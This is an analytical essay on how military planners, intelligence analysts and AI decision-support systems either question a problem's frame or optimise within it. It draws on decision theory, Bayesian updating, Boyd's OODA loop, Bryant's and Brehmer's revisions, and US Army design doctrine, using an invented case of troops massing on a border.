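# Questioning the Frame or Optimising Within It: Human Analysts and AI in Military and Intelligence Decision Cycles

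## What is the difference between solving a problem and questioning how it is framed?

Military headquarters and intelligence agencies work in decision cycles. A staff gathers information, interprets it, decides, acts, and then starts again, taking into account what the action changed. The best-known model is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised to describe decision-making in conflict. Operational planners, intelligence analysts and targeting staffs have their own cycles, with different steps and names.

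Every decision cycle runs inside a frame, which is the set of goals, options, possible explanations and categories that people use to pose a problem and read the evidence. A staff optimises within the frame when it keeps all of these fixed and looks for the best answer, and it reframes when it changes any of them. For example, an air staff may be ordered to pick which bridges to bomb so that an enemy army runs short of supplies. Ranking the bridges, however cleverly, is optimising. An officer who points out that the supplies have started to come by barge, or who asks whether an army short of supplies would give up, is proposing a change of frame.

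AI decision-support systems now do part of this work. They sort information, assess a situation or recommend actions, while a person formally makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems can pick out tanks and aircraft in sensor feeds, compile intelligence from phone calls and social media posts, and rank courses of action. The people who work with this software may keep questioning the frame, or they may end up choosing among the options it ranks. Telling which has happened requires a more precise account of what questioning a frame involves.

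### Fixed sets and changed sets

Decision theory has an exact way to put the difference. A decision problem consists of a set A of actions, a set S of states (the ways the world might turn out to be) and a function U(a, s) that scores the result when the decision-maker takes action a and the true state is s. The decision-maker gives each state a probability P(s) and picks the action with the highest expected value:

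EV(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summed over every s in S

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, call this the major theory of decision-making under risk. They use "decision frame" to mean a decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice, which is very nearly the same as A, U and S.

New information can change the probabilities enough to overturn the choice, but this is still optimising because the sets stay the same. Reframing changes the sets or the scoring, for example by adding an action, splitting one state into two, or dropping a goal. The formula doesn't show when to do this, because it takes A, S and U as inputs and returns the best member of A, even when every member is bad.

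Some omissions from S also cannot be repaired by working within the frame. Suppose that mobilising the reserves is expensive and helps only if a neighbour invades, and that nobody has included invasion in S. Not mobilising is then better in every listed state, so it has the higher expected value whatever their probabilities. Even perfect intelligence about the listed states would not change the decision.

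Psychologists use the phrase "framing effect" for a change in people's choices caused by wording alone, which the same paper by Tversky and Kahneman made famous. They asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saved nobody. 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same choice in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Only 22% took the certain option. Saving 200 out of 600 means letting 400 die, so the sets of actions, states and outcomes are identical in both versions, and people who switch between the two are being inconsistent. A reframing in the sense used here changes those sets, so switching may be exactly right.

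Another experiment in that paper comes closer to reframing. People made two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the gamble on the loss, while 3% took the opposite pair. Yet the opposite pair is better whether people win or lose, because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular pair gives the same chances of winning $240 and losing $760. When respondents saw the combined bets as a single choice, all 86 picked the better one. Treating the problem as one decision led people to the better option, which most had missed when weighing each decision separately.

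### Troops on a border

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, does not reveal that an explanation is missing, however much evidence arrives. A small invented case shows why.

Troops mass on a border, and an analyst lists two explanations, an exercise (probability 0.70) and a bluff meant to extract concessions (0.30). The analyst then sees two signs of field medical preparation, such as a surgical unit moving forward and a stockpile of blood. Each sign has probability 0.02 if this is an exercise, 0.10 if it is a bluff and 0.80 if it is an invasion. The signs are independent given the explanation, so the probability of seeing both is the square of these figures. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the table, the closed list has only the analyst's two explanations.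 The open list adds invasion with a starting probability of 0.05 and scales the other two down proportionally.

| Explanation | Probability of both signs | Closed list, before | Closed list, after | Open list, before | Open list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.0004 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.665 | 0.01 |
| Bluff | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.285 | 0.08 |
| Invasion | 0.64 | not listed | not listed | 0.05 | 0.91 |
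| Overall probability of the evidence | | 0.0033 | | 0.035 | |

After reading the same two reports, the analyst with the closed list is 91% sure of a bluff, while the analyst with the open list is 91% sure of an invasion. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. The closed list has only two explanations, a bluff and an exercise. Each medical sign is five times as likely under a bluff as under an exercise, so two signs multiply the odds of a bluff by 25. A third sign would raise the first analyst's confidence in a bluff to 98%. Reports that ought to cause alarm therefore make this analyst surer of an explanation that looks wrong to anyone who has considered invasion.

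The exact figure of 5% matters less than it seems to, because a starting probability of about 0.5% would have been enough for the two signs to make invasion as likely as the other two explanations together. The problem is a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because updating only multiplies it.

The only warning within the closed list is in the bottom row of the table. Before the signs appeared, the list implied a 92% chance of seeing neither and about a 1 in 300 chance (0.0033) of seeing both, which was the least likely outcome and the one that happened. Bayes' rule uses this probability only to rescale the results, so it doesn't show in the final percentages. A small probability is also not alarming by itself, because any sufficiently detailed set of reports is improbable under every explanation, including the true one. The 0.0033 counts strongly against the closed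 list when compared with the open list's 0.035, which is more than ten times larger, but somebody must already have thought of invasion to calculate the 0.035. How people sense a bad fit without that comparison is a question for psychology.

### Leaving room for an explanation nobody has thought of

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, point out that standard Bayesian reasoning assumes the correct hypothesis is already among those under consideration, and in effect gives every other hypothesis a probability of zero. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes. She estimates that each has a 1% chance of Salmonella if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it does not. All five test positive. If these are the only two hypotheses, the results are overwhelming evidence of a bad kitchen, but she starts to wonder whether something has contaminated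 her test strips. She orders no more food, because the five results she already has strongly support this new hypothesis.

Their repair is a "catch-all" hypothesis, which stands for everything not on the list. When somebody thinks of a new explanation, they take it out of the catch-all, and the ratios among the old explanations stay the same. In the border example, a bluff ends up about 10.7 times as likely as an exercise whether or not invasion is on the list. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes the same method, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called "extending the conversation". The ratios among the old models stay the same, but the overall probability of the evidence changes. So an analyst who thinks of invasion late can rerun the calculation with the two signs already seen, without discarding earlier work or waiting for a third sign.

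The catch-all cannot alert an analyst that the listed hypotheses may all be wrong. It means only "none of the above", so there is no definite probability of seeing a forward surgical unit if it is true. An analyst may prudently reserve 5% for the unknown, but has no definite way to raise that figure in response to evidence until someone turns the catch-all into a specific hypothesis.

Later work found further limits. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses the classical guarantee that beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis as data accumulate, and offers an altered version that keeps a form of that guarantee. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) finds that a rule that preserves old ratios is useful when a new possibility is of a familiar type. When the decision-maker discovers a whole new dimension of the problem, the rule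 becomes trivial except in special cases, and the old probabilities offer little guidance. The border analyst, for example, might discover that the troops answer to a faction and not to the government, which could be true or false under any explanation on the list.

In theory, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) solves the problem of missing hypotheses by starting from a class large enough to contain any reasonable one. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability of 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. But no general procedure can calculate K, and no intelligence staff has such a list, so the problem remains in practice. The scheme does offer a useful caution about reframing, because a hypothesis tailored to the evidence detail by detail needs a long program and so starts with a tiny probability. Anyone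 can invent an explanation that fits two medical reports perfectly, but invasion deserves its 5% because it is simple and was plausible before the reports came in.

### Changing the answer, changing the goal

The frame includes goals as well as the list of explanations. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön gave the classic account of how organisations change their goals. Their *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* defines single-loop learning as a change in strategies of action, or in the assumptions beneath them, that leaves the organisation's values unchanged. In double-loop learning, the values change. Argyris and Schön take the distinction from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and illustrate it with a thermostat. Opening and closing a valve to hold a room at the set temperature corresponds to single-loop learning, and changing the setting corresponds to double-loop learning.

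By this definition, adding invasion to the list may be only single-loop learning. The analyst corrects an assumption but keeps the same goal, an accurate forecast. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether the warning staff should keep treating a false alarm as the worst thing that can happen to them. Reframing here covers both, but the distinction is useful because an organisation that readily accepts a new explanation may strongly resist a new goal.

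Argyris and Schön's main example shows how such a conflict begins. A chemical firm sets up a research division to grow. The division succeeds, but its inventions would take the firm from the intermediate materials it understands into unfamiliar consumer products. The managers want both growth and predictability, and now find that they cannot have both. Making the division more efficient only worsens the conflict. If the chief executive settles it by power alone, Argyris and Schön do not call the result learning. If the managers find a kind of research that suits the existing business, they have solved what looked like a double-loop problem with single-loop learning, which is sometimes enough.

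In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, first published in the 1970s, Argyris (1982) argues that organisations design information systems for single-loop learning, in which people find and correct departures from a policy without examining the policy itself. He describes the top managers of a large newspaper, bitter rivals who insisted that a clearer structure and tighter financial reporting would end their quarrels. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new financial system, where they were more difficult to reach than before. This is one consultant's account of one newspaper, but the mechanism is plausible.

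In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983), a chapter of *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön uses the term "problem setting" for the work that comes before any optimising, which is deciding what the decision is, which ends to pursue and which means are available. Engineers who know what road to build have techniques for building it well. Deciding what road to build involves geography, money and politics, and no technique settles it. One of Schön's examples is operations research, which grew out of the wartime use of mathematics in submarine search and bomb tracking, where the aim was clear. After the war, modellers applied it to business policy, housing and criminal justice. Schön says the models were useful for inventory control and logistics but generally failed where the problem was less clearly defined, and that many modellers carried on regardless.

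Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planning scholars at Berkeley, had gone further in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). They separated "tame" problems, such as a chess position or an equation, from "wicked" ones, such as poverty or street crime. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because what planners need to know about it depends on how they think it might be solved. Street crime calls for one remedy if the cause is too few police and another if the cause is too many guns. Wicked problems also have no complete list of possible solutions and no clear end point, and each attempt to solve one permanently changes the situation. In the formula's terms, nobody can write down A or S, and people disagree about U. Many insurgencies look like this. The border example does not, because the troops will eventually attack or go home, and everyone will know which. Even a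 fairly tame problem like this one can be framed with the wrong list of possibilities.

### Detection, proposal, adoption

Reframing has three steps: noticing that the frame fits badly (detection), offering another one (proposal), and getting the organisation to act on the new frame (adoption).

People can sometimes detect that a frame is wrong while reasoning inside it. Argyris and Schön report the argument that frames are unfalsifiable, so that people who reason inside one may be trapped in it, but they also point to policy disputes over welfare and homelessness in which the parties sometimes managed to examine their own frames and work out a settlement. The closed list is somewhat unfalsifiable too, since its probabilities add up to one whatever happens. But it also put the odds against one outcome at 300 to 1, and an analyst who had written that forecast down beforehand would have had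 reason to re-examine the list.

An analyst who detects a problem with the frame but proposes no alternative is uneasy but still 91% sure of a bluff. Someone can also propose an alternative without detecting a problem, by arguing for invasion from the start on general grounds. The food inspector takes all three steps herself within one meal, since she notices the odd result, thinks of the test strips and has the authority to stop ordering. In a headquarters, those tasks usually fall to different people, often of different rank. Argyris and Schön describe how an organisation loses new understandings when the few individuals who hold them leave. If an analyst writes a paper that puts invasion at 91%, but the alert level, the reconnaissance aircraft's tasks and the orders to the reserves all still follow from the old list, the headquarters has not adopted the new one.

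## Does the OODA loop leave room for reframing?

John Boyd's final version of the OODA loop leaves plenty of room for reframing, but the simpler version most armed forces adopted leaves very little. Boyd formally published nothing in his lifetime and spread his ideas through slides and more than 1,500 spoken briefings, so many officers knew the four steps without the theory behind them. Polk writes in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that most of the US services put only the four steps into doctrine, as a description of command and control, while the Marine Corps adopted the whole theory as its philosophy of war. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) prints the slides alongside transcripts of the briefings, and much of this material concerns how people replace a picture of the world that no longer fits.

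### Breaking up a concept and rebuilding it

Boyd's one piece of conventional prose, a short essay called "Destruction and Creation" (1976), predates his diagram by almost twenty years and amounts to a theory of reframing. Boyd starts from people's goal of surviving on their own terms. He argues that to do this they must keep making decisions, which they base on mental concepts of the world, and that these concepts have to change because the world keeps changing.

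Boyd describes this change as destruction followed by creation. A person separates the parts of several familiar wholes, then looks for a connection that will join parts from different wholes into something new. People who skip the first step will only put the old wholes back together. In later briefings Boyd illustrated this with a snowmobile, which combines skis, a boat's outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tank's rubber treads. To build it, a person has to stop thinking of the motor as part of a boat.

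The analyst watching troops on a border could use the same method. Under the heading "exercise", the stockpile of blood is one more detail of an exercise. Considered separately, it suggests that the army probably expects wounded men within about six weeks, because refrigerated red cells keep only that long. Combining this inference with the surgical unit and the massed troops gives the analyst an explanation that was not on the list.

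People then check whether the new concept is internally consistent and whether it matches what they observe. If it passes both checks, they use it and refine it. Boyd's central claim is that refining a concept from within eventually makes the match worse. People adjust the concept to absorb observations that don't fit, and the adjusted concept fits the next observations less well. His remedy is to break the concept into parts and build a new one from those parts and the observations that didn't fit.

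### Do Gödel, Heisenberg and the second law support him?

Boyd rests this claim on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. In *Far from Analogies*, Richards (2017) defends him, with only partial success, against the charge that he stretched mathematics and physics into areas where they don't apply.

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a machine could list, contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. Richards suggests that a person's concepts for representing reality could reasonably count as such a system. That seems doubtful, since an intelligence staff has no axioms or fixed rules of proof. But the argument would fail even if Richards were right, because consistency is the wrong property to check. The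 closed list on the border was consistent, and proving that would have left the analyst just as sure of a bluff.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how sharply a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. The product of the two uncertainties is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For a 60-tonne tank whose position is uncertain by a metre, the minimum uncertainty in speed is roughly 10⁻³⁹ metres per second. Richards agrees that the equation has no bearing on social systems. Boyd takes a looser idea from it, that observers influence what they observe. This is often true in war, for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. For example, a patrol sent to find out whether a village is hostile may make it hostile.

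The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Boyd applies it to the match between a concept and reality, and infers that people who work within the concept should expect growing confusion. But a concept has no entropy in the physicist's sense, and the inference is false as a general rule. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity, reworked existing records of Uranus's irregular orbit, and predicted an unknown planet. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from the place he gave. He later used the same approach to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and predicted a planet that does not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity, which Einstein supplied in 1915.

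Richards points out that Boyd doesn't offer his conclusions as mathematical proofs. If the three principles are only reasons to expect a mismatch sooner or later, the essay's argument still holds, although the border example supports it better than physics does. A staff that notices a mismatch knows that something must change, but the essay doesn't give it a way to tell whether to add one item, as with Uranus, or to break up the whole picture, as with Mercury.

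### What the 1995 diagram adds

Boyd was talking about "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s. In 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he still described a simple sequence in which people observe, orient, decide and act. He drew the full diagram only in the 1990s, for his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (1995).

Boyd keeps the four steps in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, but they no longer have equal weight. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and feedback, and passes the result to orientation. Orientation gives observations their meaning through five connected elements: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis". It leads to a decision, which Boyd also labels "hypothesis", and the decision leads to an action, which he also labels "test". Both decision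 and action feed back into observation.

Reframing has an obvious place in the OODA diagram. "Analyses/synthesis" is a milder name for what Boyd's 1976 essay called destruction and creation. The diagram also labels decision "hypothesis" and action "test", which suggests that a staff should treat each decision as a guess that events may refute. The diagram doesn't limit what that guess may be about, so it could be about the frame itself.

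Two further arrows, both labelled "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One runs forward to action and skips the decision. A pilot who has flown a manoeuvre many times doesn't form a hypothesis about it, and a duty officer who is convinced that this is an exercise files the report on the surgical unit as routine without deciding anything. The other runs backward to observation, because people look for what their orientation has taught them to expect. Analysts who are thinking about exercises and bluffs will ask for satellite photographs of tanks but won't ask about blood supplies.

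All the feedback in the diagram enters through observation, which orientation steers. A wrong orientation can therefore screen out the evidence that would correct it, which makes detection, in the terms used earlier, the weak point. The diagram thus contains a mechanism for reframing and a good explanation of why it often fails to start.

Boyd nevertheless wanted commanders to rely on the implicit links. *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012) reconciles the two positions by separating how people build concepts from how they use them. The 1976 essay describes how people build the concepts they will decide with, and Boyd's later briefings advise them to use those concepts implicitly, as far as possible, once they face a thinking opponent. On this account, a force does much of its reframing before the fight and then draws on a stock of trained responses. However, a stock of responses makes a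 force predictable, as an undated article in Small Wars Journal observes, and an opponent who learns the responses can plan around them. This approach also assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the concepts to remain usable.

The diagram also doesn't show who may change a large organisation's orientation. A slide in Brown and Osinga partly fills this gap by describing the German army's idea that a mission is a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and gets wide freedom in how to do it, along with the right to challenge the mission as unfeasible if the superior's ideas don't fit the situation. This gives a junior officer a recognised way to propose a different frame, but only about what can be achieved, and the slide mentions no right to challenge whether the mission is worth achieving.

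### Does speed win, or reorientation?

People often reduce Boyd's work to the claim that "the shorter OODA loop always wins". An article from INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, calls this an over-simplification, but the reading has a real basis. In his slides, Boyd repeatedly urges officers to operate inside the adversary's loops, and in one passage that Richards quotes, he says a faster tempo will "fold adversary back inside himself" until he cannot keep up with events. Bryant (2003), in *Critique, Explore, Compare, and Adapt (CECA)*, connects the idea to Boyd's study of air combat in the Korean War. American F-86 pilots did well against the otherwise technically superior MiG-15, and Boyd credited their wider view from the cockpit and their fully hydraulic controls, which let them decide and act sooner.

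In the same slides, though, Boyd treats speed as a way to attack the enemy's orientation. He defines disorientation as a mismatch between the events a person sees or anticipates and those the person must react to. He tells officers to act less conspicuously and more irregularly, as well as faster, and says the strategic aim is to reduce the adversary's capacity to adapt while improving one's own. Grant Hammond, Boyd's biographer, writes in the foreword to Brown and Osinga's book that Boyd never regarded faster tempo as the only way to succeed. In this theory, speed works by making the enemy's picture out of date, but it does not by itself keep one's own picture accurate.

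The two readings predict different results for a side that cycles fast on a wrong picture. If speed wins, that side should still do well, because its opponent is always reacting to something that has already changed, but if reorientation wins, speed makes things worse. Suppose two headquarters watch the border. One uses the closed list, which omits invasion, and gets through four medical signs while the other, whose list includes invasion, gets through two. The fast headquarters ends up 99.6% sure of a bluff, while the slow one is 91% sure of an invasion.

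A defender of speed could argue that faster cycles expose mistakes sooner, which is true if detection depends on the number of cycles completed, but not if it depends on how long the consequences take to appear. Suppose one staff runs four cycles a day and another runs one, both working from the same wrong picture. If each would see the mistake after five cycles, the fast staff sees it in little more than a day and the slow staff in five days. But if the consequences take five days to appear, the fast staff carries out 20 wrong actions before seeing the mistake, and the slow staff carries out five.

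In air combat, a pilot who misjudges a turn finds out within seconds. Bryant remarks that Korean War pilots worked on highly structured problems, in which everyone knew what an enemy was and what counted as a firing position. In a campaign against an insurgency, it may take months to learn whether killing commanders weakens the movement. Reading the OODA loop as a call for speed is therefore sound where the frame is simple and errors show at once. It becomes dangerous when people apply it at headquarters, partly because an opponent who practises deception will want a fast-moving staff to keep acting quickly.

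### Repairing the loop

Bryant, who wrote for Canada's defence research agency, wanted to replace the loop altogether. He objects that it has no place for goals or plans and that it treats observation as the unbiased reception of facts. He illustrates the second problem with a joke about four philosophers who see a white sheep from a train to Glasgow. Each is more careful than the last about what they have observed, until the fourth concludes that they can know nothing about the sheep of Scotland. People need concepts before they can see a sheep at all. Bryant thinks the mistake has done practical harm, because staffs that expect understanding to emerge from data will look to more sensors and automation for the solution.

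Much of Bryant's criticism doesn't apply to the 1995 diagram, where the arrow from orientation to observation represents the dependence he finds lacking. He is criticising the four-box loop, and he allows that Boyd probably didn't mean to exclude the influence of prior concepts. Still, most of the services adopted the four-box version, and his complaint about goals applies to both versions, since neither has a box for what the side is trying to achieve.

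His alternative, the Critique-Explore-Compare-Adapt loop, starts from a plan and uses two separate models, a conceptual model of how the commander wants the operation to unfold over time and a situation model of how things currently are. In the Critique step, the staff identifies which parts of the plan would make it untenable if they proved false. In Explore, the staff sends people and sensors to look for evidence on those points, while a filter monitors everything else and passes on whatever meets set criteria. The staff then compares the two models. If they differ, the commander adapts by ignoring the difference, changing the means or changing the goal.

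The air staff choosing bridges to bomb illustrates this. Its plan assumes that supplies travel by road. The staff critiques the plan and identifies that assumption, then sends reconnaissance aircraft over the canals. The aircraft find barges, which the staff sees are missing from the plan when it compares the two. The commander can disregard the barges if they carry little, add canal locks to the target list, or give up trying to starve the enemy army. The last choice is double-loop learning in Argyris and Schön's sense. Bryant calls it the most extreme option, for cases where the plan's basic assumptions have failed and no change of means will reach the original goal.

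The Critique step also helps analysts decide what to look for. The catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", gave the border analyst no such guidance, but the question "what would ruin our plan?" has a natural answer, that the neighbour attacks. Negating an assumption turns part of the unknown into a specific hypothesis. Bryant adds that staffs should prioritise evidence that could contradict a plan, since confirmation only leads them to carry on as before. He finds a precedent in the aides whom Ulysses Grant, the Union commander in the American Civil War, sent around the battlefield to convey his intent to subordinates and report events that ran against it.

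The plan also determines what counts as relevant, which is a weakness. Bryant wants the situation model to leave out whatever cannot affect the plan, and sets the filter by the same standard, because otherwise the volume of data would overwhelm the staff. The filter may therefore exclude a development that the planners never connected with their plan. If the air staff cares only about supply, a report that the enemy's officers have begun secret talks with a rival government could seem irrelevant. In a note to *Rethinking OODA* (2009), the journal version of the argument, Bryant concedes that letting the plan define what to look for carries a risk of surprise. His loop gives people a better method for questioning assumptions they know they have made, but little help with assumptions they have not noticed.

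According to the Small Wars Journal article, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer noted that Boyd's diagram has so many feedback paths that it is really a set of stages with several loops. His "dynamic" OODA loop, from 2005, combines Boyd's with control theory, the study of how a system can steer something that responds late. The loop begins with a mission. A staff makes sense of the situation in light of that mission, then plans and gives orders. The orders lead to military activity, which friction may hamper before it has any effect. Sensors then report the effect, again with a delay.

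Brehmer's model adds the time that passes outside the headquarters. If a staff revises its target list every six hours and the loss of a bridge takes three days to affect the enemy army, the staff completes 12 cycles before it gets any evidence on whether bombing bridges works, and shorter meetings will not bring that evidence sooner. The staff may also mistake the lack of evidence for failure and abandon a good plan, so accounting for the delays protects against reframing too early as well as too late. Brehmer's model leaves less room than Bryant's for questioning goals, because the mission comes from outside the loop and the staff's task is to work out how to fulfil it.

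### Is it a closed world?

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) raises a more radical objection in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, which examines US programmes that aim at complete, real-time awareness wherever American forces operate. She sees the OODA loop, as military scholars present it, as part of a longer tradition of "closed world" thinking, which treats the world as a system that enough data can make fully knowable. The loop is supposed to let a force keep its balance by continual correction. She argues that this depends on treating the contingencies and ambiguities of relations on the ground as noise that hides a clear signal. In her view, the pursuit of closure keeps US interventions destructive and renews enmity.

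In this report's terms, she is describing optimisation within a frame whose categories nobody questions. Such a system could become very good at finding members of a hostile network without anyone asking what made them hostile, or whether the last strike led more people to join.

Boyd's texts contain a strong reply, because he thought closure was fatal. In one of his slides on command and control, he concluded that a system that hinders contact with the outside environment will turn inward and produce confusion and disorder. In *The Strategic Game of ? and ?* he stated that people cannot determine the character of a system from within it, and that without an outside world "we come unglued". He even recommended inflicting closure on an enemy. If the programmes Suchman studied treat ambiguity as noise, Boyd would have expected them to fail.

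That reply answers Suchman's objection to Boyd's account of how people explain the world, but much of the objection still holds against his account of their goals. Boyd's openness to new explanations serves a purpose he doesn't question. In the opening slides of *Patterns of Conflict*, his longest briefing, he concludes that "life is conflict, survival, and conquest", and the strategic aim remains to reduce the adversary's capacity. He does allow that people can change sides, since his grand strategy seeks to draw uncommitted groups and potential adversaries towards one's own philosophy, but the contest itself continues. A staff could follow Boyd faithfully, break up every explanation it holds and never ask whether it should be fighting these people.

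### From a loop to an arrow

The newest version of the dispute concerns AI. White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, argued in November that AI is turning the OODA loop into a straight line, which he calls "predict-act". He describes three stages. Software first merges observation and orientation into recognition, as when the F-35 combines radar, camera and data-link feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Recognition then gives way to anticipation, for example when software uses past enemy movements, supply paths and terrain to forecast where defensive positions will appear days later. Finally, the decision step disappears, and the system makes a prediction, attaches a confidence score, and acts once the score crosses a threshold a person set beforehand.

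White worries that such a system predicts what will happen without understanding why. An adversary can feed it false signals, and a model trained on history will miss an event with no precedent. He compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

In the border example, a system with the closed list would report a 91% probability of a bluff after two medical signs, which is enough to cross a 90% threshold. Raising the threshold to 98% would delay the mistake by only one more sign. White proposes a higher threshold as one of the safeguards for ambiguous crises, but it doesn't fix this error because the score compares only the explanations on the list.

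The extent of the change is less clear than White suggests. His strongest examples of predict-act are defensive weapons such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically tracks and fires at incoming missiles. Phalanx entered service in 1980, fifteen years before Boyd's diagram, and it works in a setting where the frame is unusually simple. White reports that predictive software increasingly generates courses of action for whole operations, with confidence levels attached, but he names no system that carries one out on its own.

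An unnamed reader, commenting beneath White's article, makes the more basic objection that merging sensor feeds does not speed up orientation. The fused picture is better observation, selected by an algorithm, and a commander who acts on it directly may have skipped orientation altogether. The reader also describes a confidence score as hardened history, because it reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled months or years before deployment.

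Those two points are in slight tension, and the second is stronger. If the software contains assumptions about the enemy, something like orientation has already taken place, among people who were not in the headquarters. (James Johnson, a scholar of AI and strategy, denies that machines can orient at all.) Predict-act also resembles the implicit link that Boyd himself drew from orientation to action, which skips the decision. The difference is that this orientation is now held in the software. Experienced officers can revise their orientation within a day if they see something strange in the field, while a trained model usually keeps its categories until somebody retrains it. A staff that wants to reframe now has to change both its own thinking and the software's list of categories.

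Good performance does not show that the list is sound either. In *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the psychologist Brandt Smith argues that success delays reorientation. Smith describes a unit whose AI-assisted targeting goes well at first, so confidence grows and people ask fewer questions. When the results begin to slip, analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data, but do not question whether the pattern they are tracking still means what it did. AI worsens the problem by leaving less time for doubt. In Smith's simple simulation, agents settle on a winning strategy, the environment changes halfway through, and the agents that rely most on past success recover last. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but Smith has no data from real units to show how common it is.

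Simple arithmetic makes the delay plausible. Suppose a targeting team will re-examine its assumptions when its overall success rate drops below 80%. It has succeeded in 90% of its strikes when the enemy changes its habits and the true rate falls to 50%. If the team had carried out 50 strikes before the change, it would need about 17 more to bring the overall rate down to 80%. If it had carried out 200, it would need about 67 more. Working faster would shorten the delay in days, but the team would still carry out the same number of strikes on the old assumption.

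## Who may reopen the problem in planning, intelligence and targeting?

A targeting team may realise that its assumptions have failed and still lack the authority to change them. Who has that authority differs between planning, intelligence and targeting. A planning staff writes its own problem statement, and its commander can order it to start again. Intelligence analysts answer questions set by other people, and they may revise almost any explanation but cannot change policy goals. A targeting staff receives its objectives from above, and its own procedure has no step for changing them.

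### Planning: the second step of seven

US Army staffs at battalion level and above plan with the military decision-making process. A staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, war-games them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one and writes the orders. The staff defines the problem in the second step, mission analysis, by writing a problem statement, and uses the later steps to look for the best way to solve it. *An Integrated Planning System* (Greer, Banach and colleagues, 2018), a handbook for the Army Research Institute, calls this "solving the problem right", as opposed to solving the right problem.

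Even that second step is often cursory. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on avoidable planning mistakes, cites a manual that gives mission analysis about 30% of the planning time, and criticises staffs that instead "jump right to course of action development". A staff that does this in effect takes its problem statement from the higher headquarters' order.

The Army took its remedy from systemic operational design, which Shimon Naveh, a reserve brigadier general, and his colleagues began developing in the mid-1990s at the Israeli military's Operational Theory Research Institute. The method drew on systems theory, architecture and French philosophy. Its designers investigated a superior's directive along with everything else, asking why it had been issued at that moment and what it assumed. Some Israeli officers later blamed the method's vocabulary for confused orders in the 2006 Lebanon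 war.

Teachers at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies started working with Naveh in 2005. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) then put parts of his method into an American planning model in *The U.S. Army Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design* (2008). The Army did not keep the full version, which, according to its *Unleashing Design*, proved "too complicated and staff-centric for most operational commanders". A simpler method entered doctrine in March 2010 with *FM 5-0*, the Army's manual on the operations process.

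The commander personally leads this simpler method, now called Army Design Methodology. The staff describes the environment as it is and as the commander wants it to become, identifies the problems that stand between the two, and sketches a broad approach to them. The results feed into mission analysis. The doctrine also covers starting again, which it calls reframing. In the 2012 edition that Greer and colleagues quote, commanders "decide to reframe after realizing" one of these things:

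- the desired conditions have changed;
- the desired conditions are not achievable;
- the current approach cannot achieve them;
- the mission or end state has changed.

The Lightning Press' *Army Design Methodology (ADM)* reprints more recent wording, which says "the commander may decide to reframe" if the approach is no longer feasible or acceptable within the higher commander's intent, or if the environment changes significantly. The staff then reviews the hypotheses, conclusions and decisions behind the approach, and may restart planning from scratch.

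Each of these triggers is either a change in the situation or a sign of failure. If a staff misread the problem at the start but its reports still look good, none of them applies. Under the newer wording, the approach is also judged against the higher commander's intent, so the intent itself stays fixed.

Greer and colleagues add that the doctrine implies the staff can begin a reframe, but in practice the commander directs it. This makes sense because a new frame affects every operation and supply task that follows, and the unit has to keep fighting while it reframes the problem.

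Greer and colleagues' main example is a battalion that had framed its problems at home before deploying to Afghanistan. After about 60 days its leaders realised that these were not the problems they faced every day, so the commander turned the staff into a design team, which started again and identified ten connected problems. Greer and colleagues call the operations that followed highly successful but give no measure of this. The battalion apparently kept its aims of neutralising the insurgents, building capable Afghan forces and helping the government extend its influence, which makes this thorough single-loop learning in Argyris and Schön's terms.

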